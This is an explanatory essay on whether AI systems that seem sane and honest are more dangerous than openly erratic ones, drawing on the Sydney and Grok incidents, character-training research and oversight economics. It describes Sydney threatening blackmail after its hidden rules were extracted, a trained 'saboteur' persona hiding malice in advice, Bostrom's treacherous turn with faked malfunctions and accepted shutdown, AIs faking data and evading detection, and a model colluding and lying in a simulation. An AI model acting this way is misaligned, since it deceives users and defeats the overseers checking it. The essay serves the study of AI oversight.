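# Whether AI Systems That Appear Sane and Honest Are More Dangerous Than Openly Erratic Ones

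## The two kinds of AI system being compared

Most chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer calmly, keep to the subject and are right often enough to be useful. A few have threatened their users, declared love to them or praised Hitler. Some writers on AI safety argue that the calm systems are more dangerous, because people stop checking them and give them more power. Others reply that visible faults also cause harm and seldom work as warnings, and that good behaviour is at least some evidence of a good system.

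A *sane-seeming system* is an AI system whose ordinary behaviour looks calm, competent and truthful. An *openly erratic system* is one whose faults, such as threats, wild claims or obvious errors, are plain to its users. Both terms describe only what users can see. A system of either kind may or may not be *aligned*, meaning that it tries to do what its makers and users intend, and its capability, meaning how hard a task it can carry out, may be low or high.

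### Sydney and MechaHitler

Microsoft opened a new version of its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023, with a chat feature built on OpenAI technology. Within days testers were publishing conversations with a character called Sydney, the feature's internal code name. Marvin von Hagen, a German student who had got the chatbot to reveal its hidden rules and posted them, asked what it knew about him, and it called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", in a message that then vanished. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* describes both cases. In the New York Times, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes a two-hour session on the evening of 14 February.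 Roose had invited dark talk by asking about Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self". About an hour in, though, the chatbot began declaring its love for him and claiming that he did not love his wife, and it returned to the subject even after he asked for help buying a rake. By 24 February, according to *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023), Microsoft had capped the length of chats and the chatbot politely refused to answer questions about Sydney.

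Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its @grok account on the social network X replies to people who tag it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update reactivated a set of discarded instructions, according to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The next day the account posted antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, it replied "Adolf Hitler, no question", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Some users were baiting it, including one who had offered it a choice between the names MechaHitler and GigaJew. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* suggests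 that the attention its answer attracted may have pushed later answers the same way, because the account draws on live posts from X. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off the replies.

Neither product was erratic for everybody. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, Microsoft attributed the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions and reported that 71% of testers' ratings of the AI-written answers were a "thumbs up". When it announced the cap, Microsoft added that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Most testers therefore had a sane-seeming search assistant, while a few had Sydney. Grok's behaviour differed by product, and Understanding AI notes that the Grok chatbot on xAI's own website did not change that day. So "sane-seeming" and "openly erratic" describe how a system behaves for a particular group of people in a particular setting,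 and both labels can apply to the same underlying model.

### Where a chatbot's manner comes from

A chatbot begins as a *base model*, a program that developers train on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. A base model has no fixed character and can write a villain's lines in a script as readily as a librarian's. Given only the line "What's the capital of France?", it might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text. If the same line appears in a script between a user and an assistant, the most likely continuation is an answer.

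Developers then train the model to play one role consistently, a stage called *post-training*. OpenAI set the pattern in early 2022 with a system named InstructGPT. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI first trained the model on sample conversations that people had written. It then hired 40 contractors to rank rival replies by how well they followed guidelines for a good assistant, and used reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever earns a high score, to make the preferred kind of reply more common. This training rewards politeness, among other things, so a pleasant manner is a product feature that a company chose to build, and its absence can mean only that the company did less of this training. In a comment reprinted in the roundup *AI #1*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern speculated at the time that this had happened with Sydney, and that Microsoft, in its hurry to beat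 Google, had released a model with little or no training on human ratings. His guess was consistent with the much better behavior of ChatGPT.

More recently companies have added *character training*, which works from a written description of the personality they want. The big companies keep their methods largely private, so the clearest view comes from *Open Character Training* (2025), in which Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built a public version and used it to give three small open models eleven different personas. For each persona they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model answered prompts while following those statements, and the small model learned to prefer these answers to its own unaided ones. The small model then generated 12,000 texts in which it described its own character or talked with a copy of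 itself, and the researchers trained it on those too.

The results show that a model's manner can change while its decisions stay the same. Asked where to buy steroids, one model declined in a caring, sarcastic or poetic voice depending on its persona. General ability held up fairly well under the two benevolent personas tested, *flourishing* and *loving*. On a broad knowledge test, one of the models, Qwen 2.5, scored 74.1% before training and 74.2% and 74.4% after. But on a test of whether a model avoids repeating popular falsehoods, it lost about seven points under both personas. The other two models showed no such clear drop, and all three are much smaller than commercial systems.

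Maiya and colleagues also found that when they told models to drop the role-play and be themselves, trained personas mostly persisted, while personas that existed only in a written instruction often gave way to generic helpfulness. Sydney and @grok both ran on hidden written instructions on top of whatever training they had received, and xAI blamed particular lines in Grok's instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend.

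Researchers disagree about what lies behind the trained character. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME in 2023 that training puts "a nice little mask" with a smiley face on something alien, and that an unexpected prompt can knock it off. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares that view with a milder one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who all work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, liken the model to an author and the assistant to a character that the author has learned to write. They think the character's traits explain most of what users see well. If this account is complete, a thoroughly honest character means an honest system. If the underlying model has aims of its own, the character's good behavior reveals little about them. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

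### Four cases

Here, a system is *sound* if it is aligned and *unsound* if it is *misaligned*, meaning it is trying to do something other than what its makers and users intend. Either kind can appear sane and honest or openly erratic, so there are four combinations.

Developers hope the systems they sell both seem sane and are sound. Such a system can still make mistakes. An assistant that misreads a contract because a clause is too hard for it lacks the capability for that task, but its aims may be fine.

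The argument depends on the system that seems sane but is unsound. Maiya and colleagues deliberately built a crude example. One of their eleven personas was a saboteur that "hides malice in 'helpful' advice", written to make plausible suggestions that lead the user astray. In the Qwen model, this persona left the broad knowledge score almost unchanged, at 73.5%, so an examiner who relied on that test would have noticed nothing. The score on a test about popular falsehoods did reveal a problem, falling from 54.7% to 35.6%. The disguise was also imperfect in other ways, since one of the saboteur models developed a preference for being argumentative.

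An AI system can seem sane while being unsound without anyone having planned it. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, began discussing the number pi with GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Over several weeks the chatbot told him that a mathematical theory of his was powerful enough to break all known computer encryption. The theory was worthless, but during that time Brooks contacted computer scientists to warn them of it. GPT-4o had drifted into agreeing with everything, which its makers did not intend, and whether that makes it unsound is open to interpretation. It seemed lucid and encouraging to Brooks throughout, though a stranger reading the conversation might have called it unhinged.

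Erratic but sound systems tend to make comic mistakes. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing "a navy blue blazer with a red tie". Another Claude model, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered no, then yes, then apologised. Marks and colleagues attribute the arithmetic mistake to a model trying and failing to play its character, and suggest that the blazer claim came from all the human characters in the model's training text. Neither mistake is evidence of an aim that conflicts with the user's.

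An erratic and unsound system has bad aims and shows them openly. For example, in early 2025 researchers led by Owain Evans trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it sometimes became broadly hostile, even openly wishing for the destruction of the world. The same training produced both the visible ranting and the hidden flaws in the code.

Sydney and MechaHitler are hard to place in this scheme. Microsoft said the model was reflecting the tone of users' questions, and xAI said Grok's instructions had led it to echo extremist posts. On those accounts, the problem was a badly controlled performance. Threatening output shows that a system generates threats, but not whether anything in the system was working towards carrying them out.

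### Trust and overreliance

*Trust* in a machine is a person's willingness to depend on it when a mistake would matter and they cannot fully check its output. *Misplaced trust* is trust beyond what the machine's reliability justifies. *Overreliance* is the behavior of accepting a machine's output when one should have checked or rejected it.

Misplaced trust leads to overreliance when it makes a user underestimate how often a tool errs. If a tool errs with probability p, an unnoticed error costs L and a check that would catch it costs c, then checking pays whenever p × L is greater than c. Suppose a tool for summarising contracts gets one in fifty wrong, an unnoticed mistake costs 5,000 dollars and a careful check takes 30 dollars' worth of somebody's time. Skipping the check then costs 100 dollars on average, so checking pays. A user who believes that the tool errs once in five hundred puts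 the average loss at 10 dollars and skips the check. The user's only mistake is the estimate of p, which a calm and competent appearance can make more or less accurate.

Overreliance can also occur without misplaced trust. A tired clerk, for example, may know the error rate exactly and click "accept" anyway. People may instead trust a machine too little and redo work it had already done well.

### The question

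"More dangerous" here means higher *expected harm*, which is the harm from each possible outcome weighted by its likelihood. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two comparisons. The first is between two unsound systems, one that seems sane and one whose faults are visible. The second is between a system that seems sane and one that seems erratic, when nobody knows whether either is sound. Buyers and regulators have to make the second comparison because they can judge only by appearance.

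Whether sane-seeming systems are more dangerous can depend on whether the comparison holds soundness fixed. In a made-up example, an unsound system does 100 units of harm if it seems sane and 10 if it is openly erratic, because people watch the erratic one and keep it away from anything important. A sound system does no harm if it seems sane and 2 units if it is erratic. Among unsound systems, the sane-seeming one does ten times as much harm. But if only 5% of sane-seeming systems are unsound, compared with half of erratic ones, the expected harm is 5 units for a sane-seeming system and 6 for an erratic one. Which kind is more dangerous overall depends on how strongly good behaviour indicates a sound system, and on how much more harm an unsound one does when nobody suspects it.

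Who bears the harm also matters. Roose, who was using Sydney, lost some sleep over it. An erratic system can also hurt bystanders who never chose to use it. @grok tagged and abused an X account over its Jewish-sounding surname, and NPR found that the account appears to have had no connection with the woman in the picture under discussion. A sane-seeming system that fails inside a bank or a hospital may hurt customers and patients who do not know it is there.

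The comparison also has to account for capability. As Roose pointed out, Bing's chatbot could talk about hacking computers but had no means of doing it. Newer systems can act as well as talk. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues mention, Claude Opus 4.6 had the job of running a business for maximum profit, and it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. The question is therefore whether a sane-seeming system or an openly erratic one leads to more expected harm at a given level of capability and for a given group of people (users, the organisations that deploy the system, or the public at large). The answer depends on both how likely each is to be unsound and how people behave towards it.

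## The argument that apparent reliability raises the danger

The case for thinking sane-seeming systems more dangerous has four steps:

1. A system that behaves well earns people's trust.
2. People check a trusted system less often, and give it more tasks and wider permissions.
3. The system still has some serious faults, although they rarely show.
4. When one of those faults does cause a failure, people are less likely to catch it, and the system is in a position to do more damage.

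Each step is plausible by itself, but the fourth is about the harm from a single failure, and a well-behaved system fails less often. Whether it does more harm overall depends on how much rarer its failures are and how much worse each one is.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The best-known version is a story in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the web page *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints the passage. In the story, AI systems gradually take over trains, cars and military vehicles. They mostly do well, but a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement. Some people call for regulation and others for smarter systems with more common sense. Industry builds the smarter systems, accidents become less common, and the public concludes that "The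 smarter the AI, the safer it is", which the data support.

In Bostrom's scenario, a research group then develops a general machine intelligence that can improve itself and tests it in a sandbox (a closed environment), where it behaves better as it gets smarter. Anyone who still objects is in a weak position, because earlier alarmists were wrong, large industries and many careers depend on going ahead, and the test results are as good as they could be. The researchers let the system out, and the outcome is disastrous. He sums this up as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls the change a *treacherous turn*, in which the AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough.

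The researchers in Bostrom's story test carefully and draw a reasonable inference from good data. They go wrong because all the data come from systems too weak to gain anything by misbehaving. The story therefore requires the system's behaviour to change at some level of capability. The four steps require only a small, constant failure rate, so they are easier to satisfy, but the likely harm is less extreme.

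Bostrom describes several ways a treacherous turn could happen. The AI might behave well in order to build up strength. It might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, accepting its own shutdown so that engineers place more trust in a successor with the same goals. It might also have no plan at first. If its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, it will give good answers and earn money until it becomes intelligent enough to realize that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

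The obvious reply is that developers can test a system thoroughly before releasing it. John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), discusses Bostrom's answer that a friendly and an unfriendly AI both have reason to behave well during a test. Danaher points out that if both would behave well, no amount of testing could reassure anyone, and a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding its abilities. He suspects that Bostrom, who reasons in terms of probabilities, would give some weight to a large body of good evidence, but does not find him saying so in the chapter.

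Other critics say that today's chatbots do not fit the story, because they do what their users want and are not biding their time. They think this good behaviour should make people more hopeful about alignment, even if it cannot settle how systems much smarter than these will behave. Defenders of Bostrom answer that the electrodes example covers a system that is sincerely helpful until it becomes clever enough to see an alternative. They add that a model that can barely carry out long plans could not yet show whether it is that kind of system. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that systems can become aware that they are being tested and are already adjusting their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This is far from plotting a takeover, but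 it makes a clean result from the sandbox less informative.

### The argument applied to chatbots

A more recent version of the argument starts from the fact that companies train chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest. People are not reliably any of these things. So users see less need to check a chatbot's work than a colleague's, and businesses have a reason to prefer the chatbot even if it is no smarter or cheaper. As AI systems take on more work and decisions, people stop taking part in the day-to-day running of the economy before anyone has established the systems' underlying values.

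Proponents of this argument compare AI with gene editing. Suppose laboratories could use gene editing to produce children with an average IQ of 150, and later 200. People would expect them to have the usual human selfishness, and would want stronger checks on any high office they held. An AI system of similar ability meets less suspicion because its manner is so pleasant. Some conclude that developers should deliberately give AI systems visible flaws, which is a separate question. The comparison works only if the AI's good character is shallow. If training has made it more honest than most humans, people are right to trust it more than they trust most humans.

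Training may also hide the faults that it fails to remove. Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* tells a hypothetical story in which AI systems fake research data and steal money to meet their targets. Companies respond by training against each kind of incident, and incidents become rare. One character charts the decline and projects that a big enough model should essentially never have an incident. Another replies that the systems may just be getting better at avoiding detection. The blog calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his doping so well that he seemed unusually clean. The story is meant to illustrate the risk, and most of the arguments that the risk is real are elsewhere.

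This argument differs from the complaint that AI systems are too obedient, because an obedient system can cause harm without first winning trust through good behaviour. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) blames harms such as sudden market crashes on systems that followed their designers' mistaken specifications exactly.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its tasks, people check a share k of the tasks, a check catches a failure with probability d, and an uncaught failure costs L. Then

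expected harm per task = p × (1 − k × d) × L

The term in brackets is the share of failures that get through. Good behaviour lowers p. Trust lowers k, and may raise L.

Suppose checking catches 90% of failures (d = 0.9) and each uncaught failure does 100 units of harm (L = 100). An openly erratic system fails on 5% of tasks, and its users check everything, so the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5 per task. A sane-seeming system fails on 1% of tasks, and its users check nothing, so the expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 per task, twice as much even though it fails a fifth as often. An unchecked system does less harm than a fully checked one only if it fails less than 1 − d times as often, which here means a failure rate below 0.5%.

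The result depends on how good the checks are. When checks catch 80% of errors (d = 0.8), the two systems do equal harm, and below that the sane-seeming one does less. Real checks can catch far fewer. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) applied a similar model to the records of a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI help. They inferred that the clinician had caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. At that rate the erratic system would do about 4.5 units of harm per task, against 1.0 for the sane-seeming one. This is one clinician, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of how to fit the model to data. But it shows that the argument holds only if people check erratic systems both often and well.

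Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* gives the example of a robotic car. If the car makes the right decision 99% of the time, the driver has to grab the wheel every day and stays alert. If it is right 100% of the time, the driver can safely relax. A car that is right 99.99% of the time would crash on one day in a hundred if the driver never intervened. Watching it feels pointless, so the driver's attention and skills fade, and within a couple of months it crashes. The 99.99% car fails a hundredth as often as the 99% car, so it is more dangerous only if an alert driver catches more than 99% of mistakes. That seems possible for a driver, since a car drifting out of its lane is easy to see, but it would be much harder for somebody checking legal summaries.

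### What a careful user would do

Suppose a check costs c = 1 and the user knows p and bears the whole loss. Because a check can now miss a failure, the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile becomes p × d × L > c, or p above about 1.1% in this example. The table applies this rule to systems of increasing reliability.

| Failure rate p | Does the user check? | Harm per task | Cost of checking | Total cost |
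|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2% | Yes | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1% | No | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5% | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Harm rises from 0.2 to 1.0 as the failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, because the user stops checking. This is the valley Arbital describes. But the total loss, counting both harm and the effort of checking, must keep falling as the failure rate falls, because the user could always check a better system as much as a worse one, and stops only when stopping reduces the total loss.

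Economists have built more general models with the same sudden drop. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a worker's effort drops suddenly when reliability reaches (β − γ)/β, where β measures how much effort adds to output and γ measures how burdensome effort is. Replacing β with d × L and γ with c gives the rule above, with the threshold at 98.9% reliability. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a rational person may accept advice from an AI less accurate than they are, because overriding it is not worth the effort.

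So, as long as a check works equally well on both systems, greater reliability can make things worse only if the user underestimates p, other people bear the loss, or the stakes rise with trust. The figures are made up, so they can show only why these conditions matter. The following sections test each condition against experiments and the record of deployed systems.

### Underrating the failure rate

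The user who thought the contract tool too reliable to be worth checking made this mistake. Someone who puts a system's failure rate at 0.5% when it is 2% loses 2.0 per task, compared with 1.5 if they had used the erratic system and 1.2 if they had checked.

Experience alone can easily lead sensible people to conclude that a more reliable system is nearly perfect, even without charm or flattery. If a system fails on 2% of tasks, more than a third of users will see no failure in their first 50 tasks. With a 5% failure rate, only about 8% will.

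A wrong estimate of the error rate does damage only when the believed rate and the true rate fall on opposite sides of the threshold for checking. A user who believes the rate is 0.2% when it is 0.9% is still right to skip the checks, and one who believes it is 3% when it is 5% checks anyway. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much, and more of them end up doing worse work. Workers who underestimate it do more by hand, so they miss some of the benefit but also avoid some of the harm.

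In Bostrom's story, the extreme case of this condition, the researchers estimate p correctly for every system they have seen but incorrectly for the one they release.

### Losses that fall on others

Now suppose the user knows p exactly but bears only part of the loss. An uncaught failure still causes the user a loss of 100, but the total loss, including what customers and the employer lose, is 1,000. The user still checks the erratic system, and the total loss per task is 6, made up of 5 from failures and 1 for the check. The user still does not check the sane-seeming system, and the total loss per task is 10. Checking that system too would reduce the loss to 2, but the user has no reason to do it.

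Huang and colleagues study a worker who chooses whether to do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. The employer cares more than the worker does about whether the task succeeds. A small difference in skill can switch the worker's best choice from manual work to delegation. Workers who are good at spotting the AI's errors become more valuable to the employer, but those who are bad at it can become less valuable, even though they act rationally and have no false beliefs about the AI. A more capable AI can increase the number who become less valuable by tempting them to delegate work they would have done better by hand.

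Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school found that paying people to stay vigilant gets more expensive as AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton describes the result in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A worker who gets a bonus for correct output will nearly always receive it by approving whatever the AI produced. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that any scheme that pays only for accuracy has this problem, and that the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's failure rate approaches zero.

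Suppose a worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which catches a share e of the AI's errors and costs the worker e²/2. The employer pays R for every correct output. Extra effort helps only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p, so the worker's best choice is e = p × R. To get half of the errors caught, the employer must pay 10 per correct output when the AI fails on 5% of tasks, 50 when it fails on 1% and 500 when it fails on 0.1%.

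Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors in a small random share of the AI's answers and pay a bonus to workers who catch them. The worker's effort then depends on the bonus and on how common the planted errors are, not on the AI's own accuracy. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a bonus of 10 is enough to get half of all errors caught. The scheme works only if the planted errors look like real ones.

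Without something like this, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational manager might limit the use of AI, let it run alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Susan Athey, a Stanford economist, and colleagues in Toronto had reached a similar conclusion several years earlier. According to Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), in their model, improving an AI sometimes harms the firm because employees then make less effort.

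The cost of checking may also be rising. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power makes tasks ever cheaper to automate, while verifying the results still needs scarce experts and slow feedback. Companies therefore have a growing incentive to deploy AI unverified and let hidden risks build up. In the worked example, if a check cost 5 units instead of 1, the threshold for checking would rise to about 5.6%, and users would stop checking even the system that fails on 5% of tasks. The argument that the sane-seeming system is more dangerous would then no longer hold, because users would check neither system and the sane-seeming one fails less often.

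### Stakes that rise with trust

The third condition concerns L. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. *The AI Safety Paradox* (2026), a post on the programmer's blog Pointers Gone Wild, argues that the chance of an agent going badly wrong may be falling, but the damage it could do is growing, because agents are becoming more capable and people who trust them connect them to more tools and services.

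The user of the sane-seeming system that fails on 1% of tasks was right not to check its work when the stakes, L, were 100, but checking becomes worthwhile once L passes about 111. If the user gives the system larger jobs until L is 400 and still doesn't check, the cost is 4.0 per task, compared with 1.4 with checking. Most of that cost comes from not revisiting the earlier decision. If L goes above 500, even a user who checks has a higher cost per task than the 1.5 that the erratic system cost on small jobs. Whether the user is worse off overall depends on the value of the larger jobs, which the formula leaves out.

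Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take the point much further in *AI Safety*. They imagine a climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so giving it to her would make the fall worse. They argue that if a serious AI failure is certain and safety measures only postpone it until AI is more powerful, the measures do more harm than good. They present this as a puzzle and ask people who reject the conclusion to say which premise is wrong.

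The puzzle looks different if one also counts the tasks completed before the first failure. Suppose a safety measure cuts an unchecked system's failure rate from 5% to 1%. A failure on the first task would do 100 units of harm, and each success adds 10 to that figure. Without the measure, the first failure comes on average at the 20th task and does 290 units of harm. With it, the first failure comes on average at the 100th task and does 1,090. The later failure is almost four times as bad, but it comes after five times as many tasks, so the average harm per task falls from 14.5 to 10.9. The safety measure is therefore still worth having in this example if people can recover from a failure. The lower average is no reassurance if a loss of 1,090 would destroy the company or kill everyone.

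Cappelen and colleagues discuss three replies to their own argument. Safety might improve faster than the danger grows, people might find ways to limit the damage when a failure occurs, or the benefits and lessons along the way might outweigh the damage. They doubt that the first can work indefinitely, because preventing harm takes ever greater precision while causing harm does not.

### Faults that checks cannot find

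The assumption so far has been that a check catches either system's faults equally well, which may be too generous to the sane-seeming one. An openly erratic system has obvious faults by definition, while the Cold Takes story is about training that removes the obvious faults and leaves the others. Suppose, then, that a check catches 90% of the erratic system's failures but only 10% of the sane-seeming system's, and that the sane-seeming system fails on 2% of tasks. Checking it costs 1 and barely helps, so the user does best to skip the check, at a cost of 2.0 per task, against 1.5 with the erratic system. This user knows the failure rate, bears the whole loss and never raises the stakes, but is still worse off with the system that fails less often.

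## How a good track record changes how closely people check

Few people decide how often to check a machine by working out its error rate. They watch a new one closely, then mostly stop after some weeks in which nothing goes wrong. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators use the term *complacency* for this drop in monitoring after long experience of a machine working well. Even a conscientious person can become complacent through a series of reasonable steps.

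### How checking fades

Users learn of failures by checking, or later through a complaint or a crash. Suppose a system fails on 2% of its tasks and a check catches 90% of failures. Someone who checks every task finds failures in 1.8% of them. If she checks only a quarter of them after a quiet month, she finds failures in 0.45% of all tasks, although the system is no better than before. She could correct for this by dividing by only the tasks she checked, but hardly anyone does. The system then seems to fail a quarter as often, which looks like a good reason to check even less.

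Someone checking a machine that works sees no result from her checking, so her attention goes to other jobs where it makes a difference. This can happen with automated cars. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed and the distance to the car ahead, but the driver still has to attend to the road, while a highly automated car leaves its driver free to do something else. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reports that drivers with either system who took up another task were less aware of the traffic than people driving by hand. However, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier results on partly automated cars as mixed. In some experiments drivers looked away from the road far more often, and in some their mental workload was about the same as in ordinary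 driving.

Skill fades more slowly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". When a machine takes over the routine work, people are left to handle its failures, often the hardest part of the job, with less and less practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper argues a position rather than reporting an experiment, and its evidence on language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) is thinner than its evidence on older machines. It includes programmers' own accounts of losing focus and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a chatbot, but neither measures how many more mistakes people miss.

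Even people who keep checking often miss things that rarely turn up. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a target, as a baggage screener looks for a knife. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Two years later, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect mostly disappeared if people could correct their last answer, so haste seems to explain much of it.

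People miss a larger share of an AI system's mistakes when those mistakes are rare, so a more reliable system is harder to check well. By Wolfe's figures, though, fewer mistakes get through overall. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and the checker misses 16% of its mistakes, 1.6 mistakes get through per hundred cases. If it is wrong in 1% of cases and the checker misses 30%, 0.3 get through. That is about four-fifths fewer, even though the higher miss rate cancels part of the improvement.

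### What happens when the machine fails

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the classic test of complacency, had 40 people fly a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, that share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse than the others at noticing what it missed.

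This experiment mainly compared steady with changing performance, though it is often cited as proof that reliable machines make people careless. The group that grew complacent included people whose automated routine was consistently poor. A system that fails at a constant rate, even a high one, may make people less watchful than one whose performance varies. This supports the argument that openly erratic systems keep people alert, because their behaviour tends to vary. But when participants had nothing to do except monitor, they caught failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was, so complacency in this experiment depended on having other work. Most office users of AI have other work, though a full-time safety monitor may not.

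Two decades later, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 such experiments to examine what happens as a machine takes over more of a job, from gathering information through analysing it to choosing and carrying out an action. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell. But when the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. These losses were most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting the action.

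Whether the gains on routine tasks outweigh the losses depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose automation gains 2 units on every task that goes well and loses an extra 100 on every failure because the operator is out of practice. It is then worthwhile as long as it fails on fewer than about 2% of tasks. For a given amount of automation, a more reliable machine brings a greater net benefit, unless the extra loss from each failure grows faster than failures become rare. Onnasch and colleagues varied how much the machine did, so their results don't show whether that happens.

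Some researchers doubt that these laboratory results carry over to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that experimental data cannot reliably predict how people will perform in them. In health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed research on software that helps clinicians make decisions. Most studies found that the software improved performance overall, but researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced.

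### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

A more direct test is to give people AI systems of different accuracy for the same job. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to judge 44 applicants for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy.

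Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. He told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback on each decision, and the results come from the other 32. The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters who had no AI.

| AI's accuracy by itself | Advice followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
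|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than any other group, a statistically significant difference. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so it is hard to conclude that the better AI made them less attentive. The data fit at least as well with the explanation that the weaker AI made recruiters work harder than they would have alone.

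The effect on decisions is much weaker. Recruiters with the worse AI were right one percentage point more often, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. On a ten-point scale that also counts the recruiters' confidence, they scored about 7.4, against 7.2 for those with the better AI, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that Dell'Acqua's instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the worse one as performing "well" and making "some mistakes". The recruiters may have reacted to those words rather than to the accuracy figures. Collins expects that the difference in accuracy would not show up in a repeat of the experiment, but is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort.

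### Why an employer might prefer the worse AI

Dell'Acqua had predicted a larger effect from a simple model. An applicant is good enough or not, with equal probability in the version worked out here. The AI gives a score s between 0 and 1. Among good applicants, scores follow the density a × s^(a−1), so high scores are common. Among the others they follow a × (1−s)^(a−1), so low scores are common. The number a measures the AI's precision. At a = 1 the score is useless, and as a grows the score gets closer to the truth. From the score, the recruiter works out the probability that the applicant is good:

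s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1))

The recruiter can follow the AI for free, or read the application at a cost C, which in the model always reveals the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1, so reading pays only when the AI's answer has more than a C chance of being wrong. With C = 0.2, the model gives these results:

| AI's accuracy by itself | Applications the recruiter reads | Wrong decisions |
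|---|---|---|
| 50% (a = 1) | 100% | 0% |
| 65% (a = 1.5) | 90% | 1.4% |
| 80% (a = 2.3) | 46% | 4.4% |
| 94% (a = 4) | 12% | 2.2% |

Mistakes are most common when the AI is moderately good, and rarest when it is useless or almost perfect. Each improvement in the AI still benefits the recruiter, but not always an employer who cares only about the decisions.

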